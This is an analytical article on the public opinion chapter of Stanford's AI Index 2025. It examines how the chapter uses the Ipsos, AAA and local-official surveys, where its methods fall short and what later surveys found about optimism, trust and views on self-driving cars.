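# The public opinion chapter of Stanford's AI Index 2025: optimism, trust and views on regulation

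## What the chapter is and how its surveys were made

Chapter 8 of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* collects survey results on what people think of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it covers whether the general public, in up to 32 countries, expects AI products to do more good than harm, and how far people trust the companies and systems involved. A shorter part covers what elected local officials in the United States think about regulation. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) published the report in April 2025, and Emily Capstick wrote the chapter's text and analysis.

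The AI Index is HAI's recurring report on the state of AI, first published in 2017. The 2025 edition is the eighth, and its other chapters cover subjects such as technical performance, the economy and education. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) gives the Index's purpose as tracking, collating, distilling and visualising data. For Chapter 8, Capstick took survey results that others had already published, redrew them as charts and added commentary, without running a new survey. The results have had a wide audience, since one of the report's twelve opening takeaways, on rising optimism about AI, is based on them. HAI kept the subject in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), where it is Chapter 9.

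Ten of the chapter's fifteen pages of results draw on surveys by Ipsos, a French polling and market research company. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, supplied figures on self-driving cars. The material on local officials comes from a study by researchers at Uppsala, Oxford, Harvard and Syracuse universities.

| Source | Who answered | When | How many | Subject |
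|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos | Adults in 28 to 32 countries, nearly all online | Late 2021, mid-2023, spring 2024 | 19,504; 22,816; 23,685 | AI products and services, trust, jobs |
| AAA | People in the United States | Yearly, most recently January 2025 | The chapter gives no figure | Fear of and trust in self-driving cars |
| University study | Elected officials of US townships, municipalities and counties | 2022 and 2023 | About 1,000 | Regulation of AI and other AI policy |

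In a footnote to the Ipsos results, Capstick refers the reader to the appendix for details of the method. The appendix has only two sentences and a link, which explain that the Index left the method out "for the sake of brevity" and direct the reader to Ipsos's own report. Someone who reads only the chapter will not learn which national samples are representative, what "global" means in the charts, or how large a change has to be before it is worth noticing. Ipsos gives most of that information on the last pages of its reports.

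### The three waves

Ipsos has carried out the survey in three rounds, or waves, which the chapter labels 2022, 2023 and 2024.

| Label | Interviews | Countries | People | Changes in the list of countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 19 November to 3 December 2021 | 28 | 19,504 | Includes Russia and Saudi Arabia, which never returned |
| 2023 | May to June 2023 | 31 | 22,816 | China missing; Indonesia, Ireland, New Zealand, Romania, Singapore and Thailand join |
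| 2024 | 19 April to 3 May 2024 | 32 | 23,685 | China returns; Switzerland joins; Romania drops out |

The "2022" label is the publication year of Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), but Ipsos did all the interviews in 2021. This matters a little because Capstick presents the comparison between 2022 and 2024 as showing shifts in sentiment since OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. The interviews took place a full year before the launch, so the measured change also includes any shift in opinion during 2022 before ChatGPT was available.

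Twenty-six countries took part in both the 2022 and 2024 waves, and Capstick uses this set when counting how many countries became more optimistic. Each headline average covers whichever countries were in that wave.

In the core of the questionnaire, respondents say how much they agree or disagree with a list of statements, including one that products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks". In the 2022 wave, Ipsos first defined AI as "computers and robots doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence", which is broad enough to cover a warehouse robot or a film recommendation. The report on the 2024 wave, Ipsos (2024), prints the question without a definition, so it is unclear whether respondents saw one. By then many of them presumably had a chatbot in mind. If so, respondents in 2021 and 2024 were partly judging different things when they answered the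 same question.

Ipsos sorts respondents into those who agree, disagree or do neither, but for these statements the chapter gives only the share who agree. The rest did not all disagree, and the share who did neither is often above 10% and in some countries above 20%.

The list of statements has also changed. Of the nine in the chapter's main chart, six go back to the 2022 wave. Two start in 2023, one about trusting companies with personal data and one about trusting AI not to discriminate. The ninth, about trusting people not to discriminate, appears only in 2024. The chapter's trend in trust covers only 2023 and 2024, because in 2022 Ipsos asked a different question, whether people trusted companies that use AI as much as they trusted other companies.

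### Who is in the samples

In the 2024 wave, Ipsos interviewed about 2,200 people in India, about 1,000 in each of twelve countries (the United States, Canada, Brazil, Great Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and mainland China) and about 500 in each of nineteen others. Outside India, the interviews took place on Ipsos's online platform and included nobody over 74. Ipsos then weighted the answers so that each country's sample matched its census. If a sample had too few older women, for example, each older woman's answers counted for more.

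Weighting can only correct for characteristics that the pollster has measured. Even with weighting, Ipsos considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in only eighteen countries: the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Great Britain, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Poland and Hungary. In thirteen others, respondents are more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and Ipsos advises reading the results as the views of the population's more "connected" segment. These are China, Indonesia, Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Mexico, Brazil, Colombia, Peru, Chile, South Africa, Turkey and Ireland.

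The two lists nearly match the chapter's main geographical contrast. The representative samples are from Europe, North America and Australasia, plus Argentina, Japan and South Korea, while the connected samples are from Asia, Latin America, South Africa and Turkey, plus Ireland. Comparing China with the Netherlands, for example, means comparing better-off, urban Chinese internet users with the Dutch public.

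In the 2022 wave, averaged over all 28 countries, 59% of people with a high level of education agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of those with a low level. The figures were 57% for high earners and 50% for low earners. If the same pattern holds inside Indonesia or Mexico, a connected sample will make the country look more favourable to AI than it is. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, because weighting may remove part of it and the gap between more and less educated people may be smaller in some countries than in the average.

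India is an exception because Ipsos changed its method there between the 2022 and 2024 waves. In 2022 it interviewed about 500 Indians online, a connected sample like the others. In 2024 it interviewed about 1,800 face to face and 400 online, and it describes this sample as covering a large part of the urban population, namely the three upper social classes in cities and larger towns. The charts in the 2024 report still carry the note "online adults under age 75", which does not fit most of the Indian respondents. Changes in the Indian figures between those waves partly reflect the change of method, because the two samples covered different sorts of people, and people may answer an interviewer differently from an online questionnaire.

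### What "global" means

Each global figure in the chapter is the average of the national percentages, with every country counted equally whatever its size. Ipsos calls this a global country average.

The Ipsos survey's country average gives New Zealand and China equal weight, so it can differ from the share of all people who agree with a statement. For example, if 80% agree in a country of 100 million people and 40% agree in a country of 10 million, the country average is 60%, but 84 million of the 110 million people agree, which is 76%.

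Ipsos says that it has not adjusted the average for population and that the figure is "not intended to suggest a total result". Capstick nevertheless writes of "the proportion of the global population" that sees more benefits than drawbacks. That is wrong, and weighting by population would not be enough to correct it, because the survey leaves out most countries, including every African country except South Africa.

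The average also moves when the list of countries changes, even if nobody changes their mind. For example, if 31 countries average 50% and a new country joins with 82%, the average rises to 51%. Between the 2022 and 2024 waves, six countries joined and two left. Changes in the chapter's global figures are often only a few points, so this effect is not negligible.

### How precise the figures are

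A survey of 1,000 people would give slightly different results with a different 1,000. For a random sample, where everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, pollsters describe this variation with a margin of error. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who agree and n is the number of people surveyed. If half agree, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way for 1,000 people and 4.4 for 500.

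Ipsos's online samples are not random in this sense. Its 2015 poll of Americans, *Healthcare and the Affordable Care Act*, includes the notice "Statistical margins of error are not applicable to online polls." Ipsos instead reports a credibility interval, which for the 2024 wave is plus or minus 3.5 points for a sample of 1,000 and plus or minus 5 points for a sample of 500 (4.8 in the 2022 wave).

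A credibility interval looks like a margin of error but means something weaker. The pollster builds a statistical model of how the people in the sample relate to the population, and the interval states how uncertain the result is if the model is right. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the professional body of US pollsters, warned in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) that the interval is unreliable if the model's assumptions are wrong, and that there is no easy way to check them. AAPOR acknowledged that random samples also have problems, since so many people now refuse to take part. It again urged caution about credibility intervals in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023). Ipsos's figures of 3.5 and 5 points are best read as the minimum uncertainty in its results.

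Much of the chapter is about change, which is less certain than a single figure because both figures being compared can be off, and in opposite directions. Each wave surveys a fresh sample, which Pew Research Center calls a cross-sectional design, whereas a panel follows the same people over time. For independent samples, the margin of error for a change is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. This is less than the two margins added together, because both errors are unlikely to be at their worst at once. For two samples of 1,000, the margin is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. For two samples of 500, it is about 7. If agreement in a country with 1,000 respondents per wave goes from 40% to 44%, the change could be due to chance alone.

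The averages have much less sampling error, because errors in different countries tend to cancel. Ipsos publishes no interval for them, but applying the same rule to the 32 samples of 2024 gives a margin of roughly 0.8 points, and a little over 1 point for the difference between two waves. Sampling error can therefore seriously distort a single country's trend, but it has only a small effect on the global trend, less than that of changes in the list of countries surveyed.

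Capstick often writes "%" for percentage points. For example, the chapter reports a 17% jump in the share of Canadians who expect AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years. That share rose from 44% to 61%, an increase of 17 percentage points, or 39% in relative terms.

### The habit of agreeing

Some survey respondents agree with whatever statement they are given, a tendency researchers call acquiescence. How common it is varies a good deal from country to country, which can distort international comparisons.

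Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, studied 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. On agree/disagree scales, they found most acquiescence (a tendency to agree regardless of the statement) among people who see themselves as similar to others, and in cultures that favour harmony and openness to influence. They also describe earlier work in which Smith estimated national levels of acquiescence from several unrelated surveys. The estimates correlated at between 0.5 and 0.7, although the surveys had used different questions and different people, which suggests that acquiescence is not just noise. Smith and colleagues conclude that researchers have to estimate acquiescence and control for it to make valid comparisons.

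Acquiescence differs even among neighbouring countries. *Clusters of cultures*, a study of family values across Europe, cites research that found more acquiescence in Spain, Italy and Greece than in Germany, France and England. *Acquiescence response styles* (Rammstedt, Danner and Bosnjak, 2017) studied almost 40,000 people from 20 European countries and attributed 15% of the variation in acquiescence to differences between countries in corruption and collectivism.

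Cruz and colleagues (2025) note in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* that decades of experiments have found highly educated people the least prone to agreeing automatically, although they analyze a survey in which the pattern ran the other way. If the usual finding holds, a more educated, connected sample in Thailand or Peru should contain a smaller share of automatic agreers than the country's population. That would offset some of the cultural effect, but nobody has measured how much for this survey.

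The usual test for acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, is to include pairs of opposite statements and count the people who agree with both. Ipsos has no exact pair, but it asks separately whether AI products make people excited and whether they make people nervous. In the 2024 wave, 76% of Thais said they were excited and 52% said they were nervous, compared with 46% and 44% in Germany and 47% and 25% in Japan. Thais' higher agreement with both statements is consistent with acquiescence, though people can also be both excited and nervous. Acquiescence doesn't explain the results in China, where 80% were excited but only 34% were nervous, because it would have raised both figures. It probably widens some of the gaps between countries in the chapter, but is unlikely to have created the largest ones.

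People's readiness to agree with survey statements distorts trends within a country less than comparisons between countries. If people in a country are about as ready to agree in one wave as in the next, the effect cancels out when the waves are compared, provided that Ipsos reached the same kind of people in the same way. That condition did not hold in India between the 2022 and 2024 waves.

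## Optimism: is it rising, and how far do countries differ?

Capstick's first highlight is that the world is growing "cautiously optimistic" about AI. The evidence is agreement with a single statement in the Ipsos survey, that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (the "benefits item"). People who agree with it may still dislike or fear AI.

Ipsos asks people whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and asks separately whether it makes them excited or nervous and whether it will profoundly change their daily lives within three to five years. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI can agree that it will change their life as readily as an enthusiast. Countries that are optimistic on one question are often less so on another. In Chile in 2024, 60% agreed that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, but only 46% were excited. In Japan, only 25% were nervous, yet fewer than half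 (48%) saw more benefits than drawbacks.

Average agreement that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% in the 2022 wave to 55% in 2024. Of the 26 countries in both waves, agreement rose in 18, fell in six, and did not change in Belgium and Peru. Nervousness about these products and services rose much more, from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, before slipping to 50% in 2024.

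Nervousness about AI products was 2 points below its peak and 11 points above its starting level. Three of Capstick's ten highlights are about optimism and none mentions nervousness, although the figures are in the main chart and the overview refers to "growing public anxiety". The 2024 edition of the AI Index led its public opinion highlights with the jump in nervousness, so anyone who read only the highlights in both years could easily conclude that people had calmed down.

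### When the rise happened

The list of countries changed between waves, but optimism also rose across the 26 countries included in both. The average of their national figures in Ipsos's country tables was 51.2% in 2022 and 54.0% in 2024, an increase of 2.8 points, close to the published 3.

China did not take part in 2023, which leaves 25 countries with figures for all three waves.

| Average over the same 25 countries | Late 2021 | Mid-2023 | Spring 2024 |
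|---|---|---|---|
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 50.1% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| AI products make me nervous | 39.6% | 51.0% | 49.6% |

All of the increase in optimism came before mid-2023, with no further rise over the following year. The AI Index reported that optimism was rising in April 2025, about two years after that increase.

Nervousness rose four times as much over the same period. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, it increased in 24 of the 26 countries. The exceptions were Spain, where it did not change, and India, where Ipsos had changed its method.

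The obvious explanation for both changes is the release of ChatGPT, and Ipsos favours it too. People who had never thought much about AI may have formed a view in those months, and their new opinions could have raised agreement with both statements at once. Nobody outside Ipsos can check whether the undecided group shrank, because for the 2022 wave the company published only the shares who agreed.

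### Whether the sceptics warmed most

Capstick also writes that optimism grew most in the countries that had been most sceptical, citing France and Germany (up 10 points each), Canada and Great Britain (8 each) and the United States (4). The figures are right, but the examples favour the claim by omitting the Netherlands, which was the third most sceptical country in 2021 and rose by only 3 points, and Belgium, which started level with Great Britain at 38% and did not change. The American increase is within the roughly 5 points by which two samples of 1,000 can differ by chance.

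A fairer test includes all ten countries that began below 45%: France, Canada, the Netherlands, the United States, Germany, Australia, Belgium, Great Britain, Sweden and Japan. Their average rose from 36.3% to 42.2%, a gain of 5.9 points. The other sixteen countries gained 0.9 points on average, or 1.6 without India. The claim therefore holds for the group as a whole, though not for every country in it.

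Regression to the mean could in principle produce this pattern even if nobody changed their mind. A country's score in one wave depends partly on chance, and the countries at the bottom of a ranking are more likely than others to have scored below their true level. Chance affects the next survey independently, so the bottom group tends to score higher in it.

The size of the regression to the mean depends on how much of the spread between countries is survey error. On average, a country's distance from the mean shrinks in the next survey by a fraction equal to the variance of the error divided by the variance of all the scores. Ipsos's credibility intervals imply a standard deviation of about 2 points for the error, and the 26 national scores in 2021 had a standard deviation of about 14, so the fraction is 2²/14², or about 2%. The ten sceptical countries were 15 points below the mean, so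 regression to the mean alone would lift them by about 0.3 points.

The noise is probably larger than Ipsos's intervals suggest. Dutch agreement went from 33% to 43% and back to 36%, which looks more like sampling noise from 500 respondents than changes in national opinion. But even a 5-point error would produce a rebound of only about 2 points, well short of the 5.9-point increase, so most of the increase in these countries looks real.

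In the same ten countries, nervousness rose from 40.6% to 52.9%, twice as large a rise as the gain in optimism, so "warming" is still a poor description of the change. In France, the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks rose 10 points, while the share who are nervous rose 17 points.

### What people expect AI to improve

In 2024 Ipsos also asked whether AI would make specific things better, worse or no different over the next three to five years. Views on these are more mixed than answers to the benefits question suggest. The first three columns of figures are averages across all 32 countries, and the remaining respondents did not know.

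| | Better | Same | Worse | Better, China | Better, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time it takes to get things done | 55% | 26% | 10% | 75% | 43% |
| Entertainment options | 51% | 27% | 13% | 71% | 39% |
| My health | 38% | 39% | 13% | 55% | 28% |
| My job (workers only) | 37% | 39% | 16% | 62% | 31% |
| The national economy | 36% | 31% | 21% | 72% | 24% |
| The job market | 31% | 23% | 36% | 44% | 21% |

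People are most hopeful about convenience. The job market is the only one of these six areas where more people expect AI to make things worse than better, though Ipsos found the same for online disinformation, which 37% expected AI to make worse and 30% better. Capstick reports only the share who expect improvement, which makes opinion on the economy (36%) and the job market (31%) look similarly doubtful. But on the economy, optimists outnumber pessimists by 15 points, and most of the others expect no change or do not know.

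These figures cannot be reliably compared with those from the 2022 wave because Ipsos asked the question differently. In 2022, it asked whether AI would make each area "better or worse", and 77% expected better entertainment, compared with 51% in 2024. Much of the difference could come from the change in the question rather than a fall in enthusiasm.

In 2024, 60% of respondents thought it likely that AI would change how they do their current job within five years, and 36% thought it likely that AI would replace that job. Most of these answers were "somewhat likely". Only 21% of respondents thought a change very likely, and 11% thought replacement very likely. Capstick's highlight refers to "fear of replacement", but Ipsos asked only how likely people thought replacement was, and some who expected it may have been unworried or even pleased. Among Generation Z, the youngest group, 46% expected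 AI to replace their current job, compared with 26% of baby boomers, many of whom will have retired within five years.

Capstick also makes a small error in naming Mexico as the country most hopeful about health, at 56%. In Ipsos's chart, Peru is first at 57% and Mexico is second. Mexico had led the year before with 61%. With samples of about 500 in each country, a one-point difference doesn't show which country is more hopeful.

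### The gap between China and the United States

The chapter's most widely repeated figures are its national results. In 2024, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed with the benefits item, followed by 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand. Agreement was lowest in Canada (40%), the United States (39%), Belgium (38%) and the Netherlands (36%). The AI Index featured this contrast in its opening takeaways, and journalists and politicians repeated it from there.

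Americans were almost evenly divided, with 39% agreeing, 41% disagreeing and 21% doing neither. Only 10% of Chinese respondents disagreed.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Stanford's research on differences in optimism. *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’* (Bove, 2026), the Fortune article that reports this, gives the figures of 83% and 39%. Sacks warned of a "fit of pessimism" and of 1,200 different state laws on AI, and said, "I worry that we could lose the AI race." His argument seems to be that pessimistic voters want restrictions, which slow American companies down and let China overtake them. Bove's summary partly reverses the first step by presenting over-regulation as the source of the pessimism.

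Parts of this are plausible. In Ipsos's 2024 results, 33% of Americans expected AI to make their national economy worse, the highest share of any country surveyed. People who expect harm will probably support politicians who promise to prevent it. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for a moratorium on building data centres a month before Davos, and Bove notes that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also wanted limits on them. If enough such proposals became law, they could slow the growth of computing capacity.

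The survey gives little support to the rest of the argument. In late 2021, Ipsos found 78% agreement in China and 35% in the United States, a gap of 43 points. In 2024 the gap was 44 points. American companies built ChatGPT and its successors when the public was no more enthusiastic than it was when Sacks raised his concern. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* covers a later interview in which Sacks still put the United States six to nine months ahead. Public pessimism might cause damage slowly, through laws that take years to pass, but a gap that barely changed cannot by itself explain why the danger should be greater in 2026 than before. Optimism is also not enough to produce a leading AI industry, since Indonesia and Peru are optimistic but do not have one.

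The gap also partly reflects who answered, since the Chinese sample overrepresents connected people and the American sample does not. This probably widens the gap but doesn't explain all of it. Subtracting the full 14 points that separated the most and least educated respondents in the 2022 wave from the Chinese figure would still leave it 30 points above the American one.

The larger problem is that Ipsos did not ask people for their reasons. Americans who see more drawbacks than benefits may be thinking of their jobs (45% expected AI to worsen the job market), their privacy or the quality of what chatbots write. If they are pessimistic because they expect harm and doubt that anyone will prevent it, removing rules could make them more pessimistic. Answers to the benefits question are consistent with both this explanation and the one Sacks has in mind.

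Sacks has since made the case against AI regulation without citing opinion polls. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had beaten the leading American systems on several benchmarks, prompted his warning in July 2026. These results are much more direct evidence about the AI race than polls are, but they don't show whether regulation or public opinion caused the American systems to fall behind on those benchmarks.

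### What later surveys found

Stanford HAI's 2026 edition reports 59% agreement with the benefits item in 2025, up 4 points from 2024, but the set of countries had changed again. New Zealand was no longer included, and China was missing from Ipsos's own 30-country results, so HAI added Chinese data supplied by Ipsos, which HAI says "may not appear in their published reports".

These changes have little effect on the average. Without New Zealand, the 2024 average would have been 55.3% instead of 55.1%. HAI's figures imply that China reached about 87% in 2025, and leaving it out would lower that year's average from 59% to about 58%. The increase therefore seems real, but it did not come from the large European countries whose growing optimism Capstick had highlighted. The changes since 2022 that HAI reports imply 2025 figures of 49% for Germany (up 2 points from 2024), 41% for France (unchanged)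 and 43% for Great Britain (down 3 points).

China's inclusion matters more for the balance between excitement and nervousness, because the two are so close. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* gives 52% excited and 53% nervous across its 30 countries in 2025, while Stanford HAI's chart gives 53% excited and 52% nervous. China is very excited and fairly calm, and adding it to the average is enough to reverse the order.

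Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) concludes that attitudes have changed little since the sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves, which agrees with the recomputed averages above. In the 2026 wave, excitement and nervousness were almost level, and often the same people felt both. Ipsos again found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average and more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks.

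All of this comes from one company's surveys. Pew Research Center asked a different question in spring 2025, surveying nationally representative samples in 25 countries by telephone, face to face or online. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both, so a habit of agreeing with statements could not affect the answers. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited.

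Pew's results support the low American figure, since the United States was among the most concerned countries, at 50%. South Korea was the least concerned, at 16%, and is also one of the more optimistic countries in Ipsos's data. The two surveys fit together less well on Brazil, where about half of people told Pew they were mainly concerned, whereas 56% of Ipsos's more urban and educated respondents had seen more benefits than drawbacks in 2024. The questions differ, so both results can be right, but this is the sort of discrepancy a connected sample would produce. Pew did not survey China, so there is no comparable check on China's 83%.

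## Trust in companies, in AI systems and in self-driving cars

People can expect AI to be useful without trusting it or the companies that use it. *Public Opinion* (Capstick, 2025) reports on people's trust that companies using AI will protect personal data, that AI will not discriminate, and that self-driving cars are safe to ride in. Trust in the first two fell slightly between 2023 and 2024, while agreement with the survey item on AI's benefits barely changed.

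### Personal data

In both years, Ipsos asked whether people agreed with the statement "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data". Average agreement fell from 50% to 47%. In 2024, 41% disagreed and 12% did neither.

Capstick's highlight describes this as a fall in confidence that "AI companies" protect personal data, and as evidence of growing scepticism about their "ethical conduct". Most readers will take "AI companies" to mean firms like OpenAI, but the statement covers far more companies, including banks that use AI to spot fraud and shops that use it to recommend shoes. Capstick gives the correct wording beside the main chart, so the mistake mainly affects people who read only the highlights.

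It isn't clear which companies respondents had in mind. In the same Ipsos survey, only 52% of respondents, and 39% of those in the United States, said they knew which products and services use AI. Someone who doesn't know that their bank uses AI may well have been thinking of OpenAI when they answered.

Ipsos also did not ask the same question about companies in general. A person who thinks every company is careless with data will disagree with the statement whatever they think of AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) covers AI companies by name, and more Americans distrusted than trusted them. But the same was true of every other institution in the poll, including news organisations. Respondents were more likely to trust than distrust only themselves, their families and their friends.

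The trend cannot include the 2022 wave, because that wave asked whether people trust companies that use AI as much as other companies. Someone who distrusts all companies equally would agree with that statement but disagree with the later one, while someone who trusts their bank with their data, but slightly less since it adopted AI, would do the reverse. Capstick rightly leaves the 2022 figure blank. The chapter therefore has no evidence on whether the launch of ChatGPT changed this kind of trust, since both comparable readings came after the launch.

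The average of Ipsos's national figures for the 30 countries in both waves fell from 49.4% to 47.0%, so the changing list of countries does not fully explain the decline. Agreement fell in 22 of these countries and rose in eight, by widely varying amounts.

| Trust companies that use AI with personal data | 2023 | 2024 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 56% | 45% | −11 |
| Turkey | 57% | 46% | −11 |
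| Poland | 55% | 45% | −10 |
| Malaysia | 61% | 52% | −9 |
| Canada | 34% | 28% | −6 |
| Australia | 38% | 32% | −6 |
| United States | 32% | 33% | +1 |
| Average of the 30 countries | 49.4% | 47.0% | −2.4 |

Brazil, Turkey, Poland and Malaysia account for more than half of the net decline. Without them, the average fell from 48.2% to 47.0%, about as much as sampling error alone could produce. The falls in those four countries are too large to be chance, and those in Canada and Australia probably are too. None of the eight increases exceeded 4 points, so the American figure is best read as no change. The phrase "growing scepticism" fits Brazil but not the United States, where most people were already sceptical.

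The decline was also concentrated among the young. Trust fell from 55% to 49% in Generation Z, while it rose from 42% to 43% among baby boomers. Generation Z was the most trusting group in 2023, but millennials had overtaken it by 2024.

Capstick writes that concern about personal data appears strongest in Japan and Canada. That is right for Canada, where 58% disagreed with the statement, the highest share of any country surveyed. Japan had the lowest agreement, at 27%, but 26% of Japanese respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. The share who disagreed was 48%, lower than in seven other countries, including the United States (52%).

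### Whether AI discriminates

Ipsos also asked people whether they trusted AI "to not discriminate or show bias towards any group of people". Average agreement fell from 56% in 2023 to 54% in 2024, or from 55.6% to 54.0% over the same 30 countries. A few countries again account for most of the decline, with agreement falling by 10 points in both Thailand and Brazil and by 8 in Indonesia. In the United States, it rose from 38% to 41%.

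In 2024 Ipsos added a matching statement about trusting people not to discriminate, and 45% agreed. Trust in AI was higher than trust in people in 29 of the 32 countries. The two were tied in India and Switzerland, and trust in people was higher only in Ireland, by 47% to 42%. The greater trust in AI is arguably the most surprising result in the trust questions. Capstick's main chart includes both percentages, but the highlights and commentary don't compare them.

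AI's lead varied widely across the 29 countries. In nine of them, including Germany, France and Great Britain, it was 4 points or less, which could be chance. The large leads were mostly in Latin America: 26 points in Argentina, 24 in Brazil and 21 in both Peru and Colombia. A habit of agreeing with statements doesn't explain the large leads, since it would raise both figures.

Respondents judged the statements about AI and humans separately. On average, people who trusted only AI outnumbered people who trusted only humans by 9 percentage points, and a majority may have given the same answer to both statements. Ipsos sums up the result as "Humans are viewed as more likely to discriminate than AI", although respondents did not compare the two directly.

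AI systems learn from human writing and records of human decisions, and can reproduce the biases in them, but some people may trust AI more than people because they think a machine has no prejudices. Experience probably matters too. Many people have seen or suffered discrimination by other people, whereas an applicant whom an algorithm rejects rarely finds out how it treated everyone else. "People" is also a very broad category, so someone can trust their own doctor or boss to be fair without trusting people in general.

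Sweden's results show why trust in AI's fairness should be compared with trust in people's. It had the lowest trust in AI's fairness, at 33%, and Capstick names Sweden and Belgium as the countries most concerned about discrimination by AI. But only 20% of Swedes trusted people not to discriminate, also the lowest figure in the survey. Swedes may be more likely than others to believe that discrimination is common, whether by people or by AI.

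These results don't show that people want AI to replace human judgement in hiring or lending, because Ipsos did not mention any particular decision, and views may be less favourable when the setting is specific. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that more people expect AI to make public services better and more efficient than expect it to be fair or to protect personal information. Many respondents were neutral or did not know.

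### What happened after 2024

The declines Capstick reported did not continue. The 2025 averages for data and for AI's fairness come from Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), and the 2026 averages come from Ipsos' *The British reserve*. The 2025 figure for trust in people comes from Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2025* (2025).

| Average agreement | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that use AI will protect my data | 50% | 47% | 48% | 47% |
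| AI will not discriminate | 56% | 54% | 55% | 55% |
| People will not discriminate | Not asked | 45% | 45% | – |

Trust dipped once, between 2023 and 2024, and has been flat since. The list of countries changed slightly from survey to survey, so one-point differences are not meaningful.

Stanford HAI's chart puts trust in people at 55% in 2025, which would mean that AI's lead had disappeared within a year. The 55% figure is almost certainly an error. Ipsos reported 45% for its 30 countries, and adding China, as HAI did, would raise that average by less than 2 points even if every Chinese respondent agreed.

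A flat average can hide changes within countries. In Great Britain, trust that AI will not discriminate fell from 47% in 2023 to 44% in 2024, and Ipsos found 38% in 2026. The 9-point fall from 2023 to 2026 is larger than chance would explain. British trust on data fell from 42% to 37% over the same period, a change of borderline statistical significance.

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a separate study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, provides a partial check on Ipsos's results. Melbourne Business School's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 48,340 people responded to the online survey between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. This was about half a year after Ipsos's 2024 wave, although Stanford HAI presents the later survey's results as figures for 2025.

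According to Stanford HAI, 53% of employees in the study trusted AI for work purposes. The researchers asked whether people rely on AI output when making decisions and whether they are comfortable giving AI tools the information they need. Ipsos's 54% on fairness measures a different kind of trust, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence. For example, a programmer may rely on AI's code every day without having a view on whether AI discriminates.

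The geographical pattern is a better point of comparison, and the two surveys agree on it. Trust in AI at work was high in India, China and Nigeria and between 40% and 48% in most of North America and Europe. The samples also have similar weaknesses, as the Nigerian respondents were more urban and educated than Nigerians overall. The researchers report that differences between countries remain after they control for age and education, which is some evidence that unrepresentative samples do not account for the whole gap. The study is less useful for trends, because the University of Melbourne and KPMG report changes over time for only 17 of the 47 countries.

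### Self-driving cars

AAA surveys Americans every year about riding in self-driving vehicles and sorts them by whether they are afraid, are unsure or would trust the vehicle. Capstick reproduces five years of results.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afraid | 54% | 55% | 68% | 66% | 61% |
| Unsure | 32% | 30% | 23% | 25% | 26% |
| Trust | 14% | 15% | 9% | 9% | 13% |

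Capstick's highlight attributes these views to "people in the United States", but the chart's title correctly refers to drivers. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma, 2025), AAA's release on the latest results, gives every figure for "U.S. drivers". AAA interviewed 1,095 adults in January 2025, of whom 888 "qualified for the study", presumably because they drive. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, a report for car buyers, makes the same mistake as Capstick, reporting that 13% of Americans would trust a self-driving car. People who do not drive could trust the cars more or less than drivers do. Some of them, such as blind people, have the most to gain from the technology.

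AAA recruits its panel by random sampling, so unlike Ipsos it can give a true margin of error, which Puma puts at 4.4 points. If the samples in other years were of similar size, chance is an unlikely explanation only for changes of about 6 points or more in the share who are afraid. The 13-point jump in 2023 is well above that threshold and the 7-point fall since 2023 is just above it, but the fall from 66% to 61% is below it. The rise in trust from 9% to 13% is borderline despite being only 4 points, because margins of error are smaller for percentages far from 50.

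Capstick correctly notes that fear was still higher in 2025 than in 2021, but the comparison depends on the starting year. AAA's *Consumer Sentiment on Automated Vehicles* (2020) found that 12% of drivers would trust a vehicle "to drive itself while they are in it" and 28% were unsure. The remaining 60% or so were presumably afraid. AAA had just changed its method, so the 2020 results are not comparable with earlier ones, but the 2020 survey used the same kind of panel as the 2025 survey. A chart that began in 2020 would show almost the same level of fear in 2025.

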